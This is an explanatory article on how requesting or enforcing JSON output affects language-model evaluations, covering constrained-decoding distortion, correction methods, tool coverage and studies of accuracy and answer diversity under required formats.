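# Structured JSON Output and Invalid-Output Filtering in Evaluations of Language Models

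## Requesting a format and enforcing it

Many evaluations of language models ask for replies in JSON, a plain-text notation of named fields and values that software can read, and discard replies that do not fit the required fields. An evaluator can ask for the format, enforce it during generation, or convert a free-form reply afterwards. These methods produce different sets of replies to analyse. Suppose an evaluator gives a model some rules and an applicant's case, and asks for a decision (APPROVE or DENY), the relevant rules and a confidence score. The schema specifies those fields and the values each may take.

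### Four arrangements

The simplest way to request a format is to put an instruction in the prompt and let the model generate freely, but this does not guarantee that the reply will follow the format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of 3 to 32 billion parameters on reasoning tasks. When they requested JSON, 65.0% of replies were valid with the instruction alone and 96.2% with enforcement. An advantage of using only an instruction is that failures stay readable, so an evaluator can count the replies that decline the task or ask a question.

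A provider's JSON mode ensures that the reply parses as JSON. OpenAI introduced the feature in 2023, and its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) states that JSON mode does not guarantee any particular schema. For example, a reply might have a "verdict" field with the value "probably fine" when the schema allows only "pass" or "fail". OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, still documents JSON mode but recommends schema enforcement wherever a model supports it. The guide also says that the developer must ask for JSON somewhere in the conversation, because otherwise the model may emit whitespace until it hits the token limit.

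Schema-constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema, so a reply that runs to completion should have the right fields with values of the right type. Turning it on may also change the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation, Claude automatically receives an extra system prompt that explains the expected format, so runs with and without the feature differ in both prompt and decoding. Removing the explanation isn't a good solution. Lee and colleagues excluded enforcement without any format guidance from their experiments because it produced incoherent output.

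The fourth arrangement uses two calls. The first contains the question without any mention of format, and the second gives the answer back to the model with a request to put it in JSON, with or without constrained decoding. The format guarantee depends on the second call, and the schema can't influence the first answer. This arrangement requires an additional call and roughly twice the tokens. Its weak point is the transcription, because the schema may have no place for the first answer. If the model first asks for more documents and the schema lists only APPROVE and DENY, the second call has to produce a decision that the first reply did not contain. It therefore seems wise to save the first reply.

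None of the four guarantees that a reply is correct or that it accurately reports what influenced the model's decision. OpenAI cautions that replies that conform to the schema can still contain mistakes, and that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. A reply that lists rule 4 in the rules field meets the schema even if rule 4 did not affect the decision.

### How constrained decoding works

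A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding software draws one and appends it to the text. Constrained decoding acts after the model assigns the probabilities and before the software draws a token.

Before generation starts, the software turns the schema into a grammar: a set of rules that defines exactly which strings count as valid replies. Then, at every step:

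1. An incremental parser reads the text so far and returns the set of tokens that may come next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. A token belongs to the set if at least one continuation after it would still end in a valid reply.
2. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the masking.
3. It divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again. This is the renormalising.
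4. It draws a token from what is left, appends it, and returns to the first step until the reply ends.

Write $p$ for the model's own probabilities, $x_{<t}$ for the text before step $t$, and $V_t$ for the set of allowed tokens. The masked probability of an allowed token $x_t$ is

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in V_t} p(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

and every other token gets zero. Speed is no longer much of an argument against doing this. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports throughput close to that of unconstrained generation, on schema-conformant JSON among other formats.

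The trouble is that the parser checks only whether a valid ending exists. How likely the model is to write one plays no part in the formula. Compare the distribution one would get by letting the model write whole replies freely and keeping the valid ones. If $L$ is the set of valid replies, a reply $x$ in that set then has probability

$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{x' \in L} p(x')}$$

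Here the probability of every valid reply is divided by the total probability the model gives to valid replies, which preserves the ratios between them. Masking instead divides each reply's probability by the product of the $Z_t$ along its path, where $Z_t$ is the sum in the denominator of the first formula, so the factor varies between replies. A reply gains most when the mask removes a lot of probability along its path, so masking favours valid replies whose openings the model would usually continue into invalid text.

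### The same model at 13% and at 60% approval

A small example shows how large the gap can get. Suppose the first token of the decision is A with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4. After A, the model writes APPROVE with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes "ask for documents", which the schema does not list. After D, it always writes DENY.

Without an enforced format, the model approves in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of runs, denies in 40% and asks for documents in 54%. If an evaluator drops the requests for documents as invalid, 46% of the runs remain, and approvals make up 0.06 / 0.46 ≈ 13% of those.

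When the mask is applied token by token, it removes nothing at the first step, because both A and D can begin a valid value, so A keeps its probability of 0.6. If the first token is A, the mask blocks the request for documents at the second step. Only APPROVE remains, and renormalising raises its probability from 0.1 to 1. The model therefore approves 60% of the time.

| Reply | Model left alone | Invalid replies dropped | Masked token by token |
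|---|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 6% | 13% | 60% |
| DENY | 40% | 87% | 40% |
| Ask for documents | 54% | – | – |

The two methods give different results because they scale the decisions differently. Dropping invalid replies multiplies the shares of both APPROVE and DENY by 1/0.46, about 2.2, while masking multiplies APPROVE's share by ten and leaves DENY's unchanged. Filtering discards the invalid 54%, whereas masking adds all of it to APPROVE, only because the request and the approval start with the same token. If the request had started with D, masking would have added the 54% to DENY.

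Masking also blocks other replies that the schema leaves out. A refusal in prose usually opens with a word such as "I", but a JSON schema requires an opening brace, so the mask blocks the refusal at the first token. The model then continues a JSON object that it might never have started by itself, and the finished reply contains a decision but no trace of the refusal. Masking can also damage a correct answer. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write 89,000 in a field that accepts only plain numbers. The mask blocks the comma, and the model goes on to write 890000.

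The problem gets worse if the decoder always takes the most probable token, a setting evaluators often use to make results repeatable. The masked model in the example then always picks A and answers APPROVE, even though the most probable valid reply is DENY. Without the mask, it would always ask for documents.

Masking can also hide a real effect in a study of how sensitive decisions are to a feature of the prompt. Suppose the feature raises the chance of APPROVE after A from 0.1 to 0.3 and changes nothing else. The free-running model's approvals triple, from 6% to 18%, and their share of valid replies rises from 13% to 31% (0.18 of 0.58). The masked rate stays at 60% because it depends only on the first token.

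The example is deliberately extreme. When the prompt describes the schema and the model mostly complies, allowed tokens already have nearly all the probability, so every $Z_t$ is close to one and masking changes little. This fits with Lee and colleagues' finding that requesting a format reduced accuracy more than enforcing it did. The distortion should be worst when a model gives high probability to an answer the schema doesn't allow. In this example, adding a third permitted value for requests removes the distortion, and the masked model returns 6%, 40% and 54%, exactly as it would without the mask.

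### Restoring the conditional distribution

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, drew attention to this distortion and gave its remedy a name. A grammar-aligned method aims at the second formula above while still producing only valid replies. In principle the correction is simple. For any partial reply, define the survival probability $h$ as the chance that the model, continuing freely, would end up with a valid reply. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the correct probability of the next token $v$ is

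$$p(v \mid x_{<t}, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \frac{h(x_{<t}v)}{h(x_{<t})}$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.46 at the start, 0.1 after A and 1 after D. The corrected probability of A is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, which equals the earlier 13%.

The difficulty is computing $h$. This is easy when the reply contains only a decision field, since one can multiply the token probabilities for APPROVE and for DENY and compare the results. When the reply also includes a written explanation, the number of possible valid replies becomes very large, and *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact computation generally impractical. Available methods therefore approximate $h$, and they differ mainly in their trade-offs.

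Rejection sampling, the simplest method, draws complete replies and discards the invalid ones. The remaining replies follow the conditional distribution exactly. Filtering in an evaluation is the same operation, and retrying until a reply is valid draws from the same distribution. At 46% validity, this takes about 2.2 draws per usable reply, which most evaluators could accept, but it is impractical for difficult formats. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the SQLite database, and 2 of 500 replies satisfied the grammar.

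Park and colleagues proposed adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp). It starts by assuming that every allowed prefix will lead to a valid reply. Each time sampling runs into an invalid continuation, ASAp subtracts that continuation's probability from the estimate, so later samples avoid prefixes that tend to lead to invalid replies. ASAp reaches the right distribution in the limit, but it finds errors one at a time, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this is hardly faster than rejection sampling when invalid replies are numerous. On the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 ASAp samples were further from the target distribution than samples from plain masking.

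Their own alternative is a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, which approaches a distribution through repeated random revisions. It generates a reply under the mask, cuts it at a random point and regenerates the rest, again under the mask. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the model and how likely masked generation is to produce it. The intractable sum over all valid replies cancels out of this probability. Every intermediate reply is valid, and the chain converges on the conditional distribution, but each reply kept takes several generations. Sequential Monte Carlo, which *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) lists alongside these two, maintains a population of partial replies and periodically resamples it.

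A more recent approach does the extra computation before the evaluation. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw 1,000 unconstrained replies per grammar, note which are valid, and train a small model to predict from the parser's state and the candidate token whether a reply will be valid. The decoder then reweights the allowed tokens by that prediction. On 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the main version took 2.52 seconds per reply, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. Its output was at least as close to the target as masking's on 12 of the 14 grammars. On a full grammar for SQL database queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one sample.

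That looks like the most practical of the corrections, but the tests covered neither JSON nor decisions. I would also expect a problem in sensitivity work, because the predictor's input includes the state of the parser but not the prompt. If the feature under study changes how often the model goes off-schema, a predictor trained on both conditions together would average over that change and hide it. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model itself under the mask, with rewards for whole replies. That may suit a product, but it changes the weights of the model that the evaluation is supposed to describe.

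When they work, these methods all produce the 13%, but none produces the 6%, because the requests for documents are outside their target distribution.

### How well the tools cover real schemas

In January 2025, Geng and colleagues tested whether software enforces the schemas it receives. They used nearly 10,000 schemas from real use, including function calls, configuration files and public code repositories. They compared four open-source frameworks (Guidance, Llamacpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the built-in enforcement of OpenAI and Gemini. They counted a schema as declared covered if the framework accepted it without an error, and as empirically covered if the reply then passed an independent validator. The compliance rate is the number of empirically covered schemas divided by the number of declared covered schemas. The open-source tools all ran with a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct,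 so their coverage figures are not directly comparable with those of the two companies.

Empirical coverage was high across the board on simple function-call schemas, ranging from 86% to 96%, and the small model reached 90% with no enforcement. On the hard repository schemas, which have 100 to 500 fields, coverage was 41% for Guidance, 39% for Llamacpp and 28% for XGrammar. Outlines reached only 3%, partly because it often timed out. OpenAI's service accepted just 9% of the hard schemas, but every reply it gave for those was compliant. The companies had evidently chosen to support a small part of the JSON Schema language reliably.

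A framework can also accept a schema and enforce something slightly different. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar accepted at least one invalid instance in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. Llamacpp blocked at least one value that the schema permits in 18 categories, and Outlines did so in 16. Wrongly accepted instances are easy to catch by validating replies again after generation. Wrongly blocked values are worse for an evaluator, because the replies still look valid even though the model could not have given one of the legitimate answers.

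These figures describe software that is almost two years old, and an evaluation schema with three or four fields is far easier than most of the benchmark. Geng and colleagues left the benchmark's easiest repository group, with fewer than ten fields per schema, out of the experiments because it was too easy. Individual features can still cause trouble in a short schema, such as a confidence score that must be between 0 and 1. OpenAI supports minimum and maximum values for numbers, except on fine-tuned models, but Anthropic does not. Anthropic's software libraries mostly remove the limits from the schema and write them into the field's description instead, and some then check the reply against the original limits. The model can therefore still return a number outside the range, and such a reply can only be rejected afterwards.

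### Refusals and truncation in current services

Both companies describe cases in which the guarantee doesn't hold. At Anthropic, a safety refusal overrides the schema, so the response may not match it. The response still has status code 200, the usual code for success, so an evaluator's program has to check for the stop reason "refusal". OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field of the response. An evaluator can therefore count safety refusals in both services. The schema still applies when the model would otherwise ask for more documents, and OpenAI advises using the prompt to tell the model what to return when the input doesn't fit the task.

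The schema itself can cause a refusal. Anthropic warns that a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger one, and suggests requesting a short explanation instead. Evaluators often include a reasoning field, so this is worth checking before a large run.

Truncation is the other recognised gap. A reply that reaches the token limit before the last brace is incomplete, and both companies tell developers to detect and handle this. OpenAI adds that its content filter can also stop a reply midway. Truncation affects other hosts too, and Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation* (2025) lists token limits as the first thing to check when JSON is cut off. Models that reason before they answer may return nothing to parse. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Responses API* (2026), reports runs in which hidden reasoning used all the available tokens and the response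 contained no visible message.

Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of listed values, so a rule listed in the schema as "Income threshold" may come back as "Income Threshold", with no error and a normal stop reason. A validator that compares exact strings will reject that reply even though nothing is wrong with the answer.

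## Does a required format change what models answer?

Researchers have mostly studied this question by measuring accuracy. They give a model the same problems with and without a required format, then subtract its performance with the format from its performance with free-form replies. They call the difference the format tax, and a positive tax means the format made the answers worse. Researchers who study decisions ask a slightly different question: whether the format changes how the model responds to a feature of the prompt. The accuracy studies can't settle that, but they do show when a format interferes with an answer at all, and how easily the effect of an unequal comparison can be mistaken for interference.

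### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started this debate with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which tested five models on three reasoning tasks: solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of a list of words (Last Letter), and working out where objects end up after a series of swaps (Shuffled Objects). The models replied in free text, in a format requested in the prompt, in a provider's JSON mode, or in free text that a second call converted to the required format. Because models are sensitive to wording, the researchers averaged results over nine versions of each prompt.

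Accuracy mostly fell as the format got stricter. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, and 49.3% when the prompt specified a schema. Llama 3 8B scored 75.1%, 64.7% and 48.9% under the same three conditions, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89% throughout. Most models lost almost no accuracy when a second call converted a finished answer into the required format. On classification tasks, a strict format sometimes helped. JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably more accurate at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses, and Tam and colleagues suspected that narrowing the possible answers prevented mistakes in selecting one.

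Some of the losses had causes other than the format itself. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Claude 3 Haiku scored 23.4% on GSM8K with a JSON schema, but about 60% of its JSON replies on that task had parsing errors. Parsing errors don't explain every loss, since Llama 3 8B had almost none on Last Letter in JSON and still scored 38 points lower than in free text.

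Dottxt, a company that develops structured-generation software, published a rebuttal based on tests of Llama 3 8B. In December 2024, Castillo reran those tests in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*. By his account, dottxt attributed the losses to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of a language model as the parser. With dottxt's prompts, structured replies scored as well as or better than unstructured ones: 77.8% against 77.2% on GSM8K, 77.3% against 73.3% on Last Letter, and 44.4% against 40.7% on Shuffled Objects.

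dottxt's comparison was also flawed, because its "unstructured" prompts for GSM8K and Last Letter showed examples written as JSON and asked for a reply in the same form. Castillo rewrote the prompts to make the baseline free-form, and Llama 3 8B still scored about the same with structured and unstructured output.

He then tried GPT-4o-mini, and the result was less favorable to dottxt. The methods scored similarly on two tasks, but on Shuffled Objects free text scored 95.1% and an enforced schema 89.8%. When he added three worked examples to each prompt, the gap grew from 5 points to 27. Adding examples had nothing to do with the choice of format, so its effect on the gap is a good reason to distrust any estimate from a single prompt.

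### The request costs more than the enforcement

Neither side had set out to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues did so by comparing three arrangements. In the first, the baseline, the prompt contains only the task. In the second, the prompt also describes the format and shows examples, but the model generates freely. The third keeps the second prompt word for word and turns on constrained decoding. The drop in performance from the first to the second is the effect of asking for the format, and any further drop in the third is the effect of enforcing it.

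The researchers tested six open-weight models (Qwen3 at 32 and 8 billion parameters, OLMo 3.1 32B, OLMo 3 7B, SmolLM3 3B and Nemotron 3 Nano) on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They ran each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format with and without enforcement, which gave 144 cells. In each cell, they compared the formatted replies with free-form replies to the same questions.

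The difference was statistically significant in 76 of the 144 cells, with 72 losses and four gains. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about seven significant cells, split roughly evenly between losses and gains. The number of gains is therefore about what chance would produce, but the number of losses is far higher. The cells aren't independent tests because they share questions and baselines, but that could hardly explain such a lopsided count.

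Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Of the 39 combinations with a significant effect, 36 showed it when the prompt only asked for the format, and the other three showed it only under enforcement. Accuracy fell under enforcement even though many more replies were valid, so the replies that broke the format did not cause the loss.

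In these accuracy figures, a correct answer inside a malformed reply still counts as correct. On the maths task, the average tax was 10.1 points when a rule-based program extracted the answers and 6.6 when a language model judged whether the answers were equivalent. About a third of the apparent tax came from correct answers that the program couldn't read.

The drop in average accuracy also understates how many answers changed. Of the questions that a model got right in free form, it got 24.1% wrong when the prompt requested a format. Free-form accuracy was 61.5%, so models lost roughly 15 points of correct answers. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so about 11 points of wrong answers must have become right. In total, correctness changed on about a quarter of all questions, though some of those changes would also occur between two runs of an identical prompt.

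The science benchmark has only 198 questions, which limits what the tests could detect. If a quarter of the answers change, the net difference has to reach about 7 points to be significant, compared with 4 to 5 points on the 500-question benchmarks. Only 7 of the 48 science cells were significant, against 41 of 48 for maths, and part of that contrast may be due to the smaller sample.

The most likely reason that asking for JSON makes a model worse at maths is that it changes how much working the model writes down. Formatted replies were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of pairs, and correct answers became wrong most often where the format changed the reply's length the most. The few gains also fit this explanation. On the logic puzzles, 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's free-form replies were guesses with no reasoning, and a schema with a required reasoning field prevented those guesses.

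Letting models reason before formatting their answers usually improved accuracy, as expected if the required format lowers accuracy by making them skip reasoning steps. Answering freely and reformatting in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two. Turning on hidden reasoning before the visible reply improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Adding schema descriptions and worked examples to the prompt left most of the accuracy loss in place.

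Lee and colleagues also tested four models through commercial services. GPT-5 nano, the oldest, scored 5.2 points lower on average when asked for a format than in free form, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored between 1.2 and 2.5 points higher. When the format was enforced, results depended on which format it was. GPT-5.4 nano handled enforced JSON well but lost 59 points on maths under enforced XML, where it wrote placeholders saying it would solve the problem instead of giving an answer. The near-zero losses therefore apply to particular pairings of model and format, and four models from three companies are too few to show that recent commercial models in general score no lower when a format is required.

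### Schema size and token limits

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (June 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points on hard competition maths when it had to answer in JSON. It was one of the models that lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests, so a required format may still hurt newer models.

The two results concern very different schemas. Lee and colleagues used one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's main JSON prompt ran to 1,774 characters and required fields for an understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a verification, and the final answer. This prompt required extra work as well as a format, so Fan added a control prompt that requested the same analysis in ordinary prose. The table gives accuracy on 100 problems, averaged over three runs.

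| Model | Short free-form prompt | Detailed free-form prompt | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of the apparent conflict between reasoning and formatting came from replies being cut off at the token limit. With replies capped at 2,048 tokens, Haiku's accuracy fell by 8 points with the extra detail and by another 28 with JSON, but 49% of its JSON replies hit the cap. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, its JSON accuracy rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below the short free-form prompt and slightly above the score for detailed prose.

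The cap doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss of 28 points, because none of its replies hit the cap and raising it barely helped (34% to 36%). Fan's explanation is that producing a complicated format uses some of the limited capacity the model needs for the problem. The effect of schema size supports this. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with one reasoning field and an answer, about the same as in free form, but 47.1% with structured steps and 36.3% with the full schema.

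GPT-4o scored 17.0% with a schema that contained only the answer, compared with 56.3% in free form and 58.7% with the light schema. The answer-only schema leaves no space for working, so the model has to guess.

The capacity account relies on spare capacity, which is hard to measure. Sonnet and Haiku had almost the same free-form accuracy on these problems, so accuracy can't be the measure here. Fan points instead to reply length. On problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. This measure is reasonable, but a model that writes seven times as much will also reach a token cap sooner.

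The evidence that Sonnet appears unaffected by format is also weak. In a later check, its accuracy with the full JSON schema was 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while its scores in the other conditions were stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's side. That may be right, but only the full-schema scores fell, and a format effect present in one version of the service but not another would produce the same pattern.

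The newest model in any of these accuracy studies is Claude Opus 4.7. On 133 competition problems, its score fell from 96.2% in free form to 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.092). Its score on the graduate-level science questions fell by 4.0 points, which is also not significant. Fan reports that the two results are significant when combined, but labels that analysis exploratory. The data are compatible with a real loss of around 5 points and with hardly any loss, so they don't show that the model is unaffected by the format.

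### Enforcement on very small models

Lee and colleagues' average loss of 1.6 points from enforcement comes from models with at least 3 billion parameters. Enforcement seems to hurt smaller models more. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 simple problems each. It compared JSON requested in the prompt with an enforced schema containing only an answer. Enforcement raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

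The size of this loss depends on how the evaluator treats invalid replies. The 19.7% includes correct answers in malformed JSON. If those answers count as failures, the score for requested JSON is 12.0%, and enforcement makes almost no difference. If the evaluator drops invalid replies, the score for requested JSON is 19.5% (12.0 out of 61.5), and enforcement looks harmful again.

The answer-only schema may also have removed working that the models would otherwise have written around the JSON. Ray's calendar test avoids both problems. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn each of 200 meeting requests into a calendar entry. The fields were the same whether the format was only requested or enforced, and every reply was valid in both cases. The model got 91.5% of the entries right when the format was requested and 48.0% when it was enforced.

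In 102 of the 104 failures, the only mistake was the meeting's duration. One request for 30 minutes became a valid entry for 180. Such concentrated errors suggest a problem between the decoder and the duration field more than a general loss of ability. They should still concern evaluators, because a validator passes every one of these entries.

SmolLM2 1.7B, by contrast, became more accurate when JSON was enforced, because its JSON had been so poor when the format was only requested. Ray's definition of the tax counts such gains as zero. The signed definition used by Lee and colleagues is better for averages because it lets gains and losses offset each other.

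### A null result and its limits

The strongest evidence against a format effect comes from Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They ran GPT-4o on eight tasks in free text, JSON, XML and YAML, using prompts converted from a common template so that only the format differed. They also varied the persona in the system prompt. For each task and format, they checked whether the format, the persona, both or neither affected the results, and found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

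The 48 scenarios are 24 pairings of task and format, each counted twice, at significance levels of 0.05 and 0.1. Format had a significant effect in two pairings at the 0.05 level and three at the 0.1 level. Chance alone would produce between one and three, so these results show little sign of a general format effect on GPT-4o.

A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, however. On OpsEval, a set of questions about running IT systems, accuracy was 25.0% in free text and 33.0% in JSON (p = 0.179). Yuan and colleagues classify format and answer as independent here, although the difference is twice the average loss from a format request in Lee and colleagues' data. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers must choose an equivalence margin (the range around zero that counts as negligible) and check that all plausible values lie inside it. Yuan and colleagues' classification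 is based only on significance. The null result is more convincing on GSM8K, where the scores were 95.4% and 95.1%, but GPT-4o had little trouble with that task in any format.

Most of the evidence so far is also limited to net effects on accuracy, so "no causal effect" in this literature means no detectable net effect. Yuan, Lee and Fan all rely on McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions answered correctly only in free form with the number answered correctly only in the required format. If JSON made 50 correct answers wrong and 50 wrong answers correct, the test would detect no effect, even though 100 answers had changed.

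The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Yuan and colleagues used a capable model, a two-field schema and several tasks that were easy for it. They found more effects in smaller models (7 of 24 cases) and none in o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. Accuracy losses appear when the model is small, the problem is hard, the schema is large, or the reply has no room to work through the problem. A recent model that fills in a short schema with space for an explanation will probably lose little accuracy.

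### Which acceptable answer the model picks

In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) studied questions with many acceptable answers, where accuracy is not a useful measure. He gave 44 models 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree" or "Pick a word", four times each. One version of each prompt ended by asking for one word only, and the other ended by asking for JSON only, with a single field for the word. Some of the models are much newer than those in the accuracy studies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

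Asking for JSON made the models' answers more alike. For "Pick a word", the most popular answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% to 64% of replies, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all the prompts, Parikh computed how surprising each model's answers were, given the answers of the other 43 models. Surprise was measured in bits, and each extra bit means an answer is half as probable. The average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits when the prompts asked for JSON.

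The format usually strengthened an existing favourite. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and the three exceptions had weak favourites to begin with. Enforcement again added little. Among the 36 models that supported it, the average was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.53 when the decoder enforced it. Lee and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that most of the effect comes from the request.

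The size of the change varied widely around this average. DeepSeek-V3.2's distinctiveness fell by half, from 2.63 to 1.32 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 0.65 bits, while Claude Sonnet 5's and Grok 4.5's hardly changed. Considered individually, only six models changed significantly, all of them towards the common answer.

Individual habits changed more clearly. Parikh found 144 cases where a model repeatedly gave an answer other than the panel's favourite, and asked each of those questions 20 more times in each format. Requesting JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of them. (The match with Lee and colleagues' 76 of 144 is a coincidence.) When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never said "cerulean" in chat and always said it in JSON. When asked for a fruit, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra both said "mango" 20 times out of 20 in chat. In JSON, Terra switched to "apple" every time, while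 Fable 5 still said "mango" 19 times out of 20. Comparing the two models on the fruit question would therefore show no difference in chat and an almost total difference in JSON.

The effect also depended on the format. XML had about the same effect as JSON. YAML and CSV had no reliable effect across the whole set of prompts, and plain square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. Parikh thinks the main cause is training models to use software tools, which usually involves JSON or XML. The results fit this explanation, but he used only one wording per format and could not look inside the models.

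The plain-chat prompt also imposed a format, a single word, so this experiment compares two restricted replies. Picking a fruit is also very different from applying rules to a case. The result matters most for judgement calls, where the rules allow either decision, because the format is less able to change the answer when the rules clearly settle the case.

### Why a format tax need not change a sensitivity estimate

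Suppose a study tests whether an emotional story makes a model approve applications that the rules say it should deny. Each application appears once without the story (the control condition) and once with it (the test condition). Decision drift is the approval rate in the test condition minus the rate in the control condition. The study can run in free form or in JSON, which gives four approval rates:

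| | Control | With story | Decision drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free form | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| JSON | 18% | 28% | +10 points |

Every approval here is a mistake, so accuracy averages 85% in free form and 77% in JSON. The drift is the same in both rows because JSON raises the approval rate by 8 points both with and without the story, and subtracting one rate from the other cancels the increase. Statisticians call this a main effect of format.

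Now change only the JSON row:

| | Control | With story | Decision drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free form | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| JSON | 5% | 25% | +20 points |

Accuracy now averages 85% in both formats, so there is no format tax at all. But the drift in JSON is twice as large. This is an interaction: the effect of the format depends on the condition. Writing $F_0$ and $F_1$ for the free-form approval rates without and with the story, and $J_0$ and $J_1$ for the JSON rates, its size is

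$$(J_1 - J_0) - (F_1 - F_0)$$

which is 0 in the first table and 10 points in the second. A study of sensitivity has to worry about this quantity, and the format tax doesn't reveal it in either direction.

The cancellation works for drift but not for the flip rate, which is the share of matched pairs of runs in which the two decisions differ. If the two runs in a pair are independent, the approval rates in the first table give a flip rate of 26% in free form (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90) and about 36% in JSON. The story has the same effect on approvals in both formats, but JSON moves the approval rates closer to 50%, where two runs disagree more often by chance. An evaluator who reports only flip rates could mistake the higher rate in JSON for greater sensitivity to the story.

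Parikh's findings suggest one way an interaction could arise. Suppose, for illustration, that JSON squares the odds of whichever decision the model already makes more often. If approval rates of 80% and 90% in free form become 94% and 99% in JSON, the drift shrinks from 10 points to about 5. If the free-form rates are 45% and 55%, they become 40% and 60%, and the drift doubles to 20. This would hide sensitivity in clear cases and exaggerate it in borderline ones. Nobody has shown that decisions behave like this, but the example shows that even a uniform change in the model's behaviour can produce an interaction in percentage points.

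A format that shortens a model's reasoning could also change how much the story influences its answer. The influence might increase if the model usually notices while reasoning that the story is irrelevant, or decrease if the story affects the answer through long reflection. The accuracy studies give no basis for predicting which would happen.

The most direct test is to run all four cells on the same cases. This takes more data than measuring drift in one format, because the interaction combines the sampling error of four rates. With approval rates near 20% and 200 independent runs per cell, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 11 points either way, so a study of that size could not distinguish a doubling of a 10-point drift under JSON from no change. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes nearly 1,000 runs per cell. Matched cases should reduce both the margin and the number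 of runs needed if decisions on the same case are correlated.

None of the accuracy studies measured this interaction. Fan found a significant interaction between format and model capability, but that concerns differences between models, not prompts. Yuan and colleagues came closest because they varied the persona together with the format, but they pooled the evidence on format across personas and did not examine whether its effect differed between them. Chun and Elkins (2026) did compare schemas within a decision task, in a study of how emotional narratives influence rule-bound decisions.

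## How the decision and rule-citation fields shape the answer

A schema for a rule-bound decision usually has one field for the decision and another for the rules that support it. The decision field limits what the model can answer. The rule-citation field may change how the model reaches its answer, or it may only record how the model reached it.

### What a closed list of decisions leaves out

A field that accepts only APPROVE and DENY cannot record "it depends", a refusal to decide, or a request for more evidence. Most evidence about such replies comes from studies of political and moral opinions. Researchers in that area disagree about whether to make a model choose.

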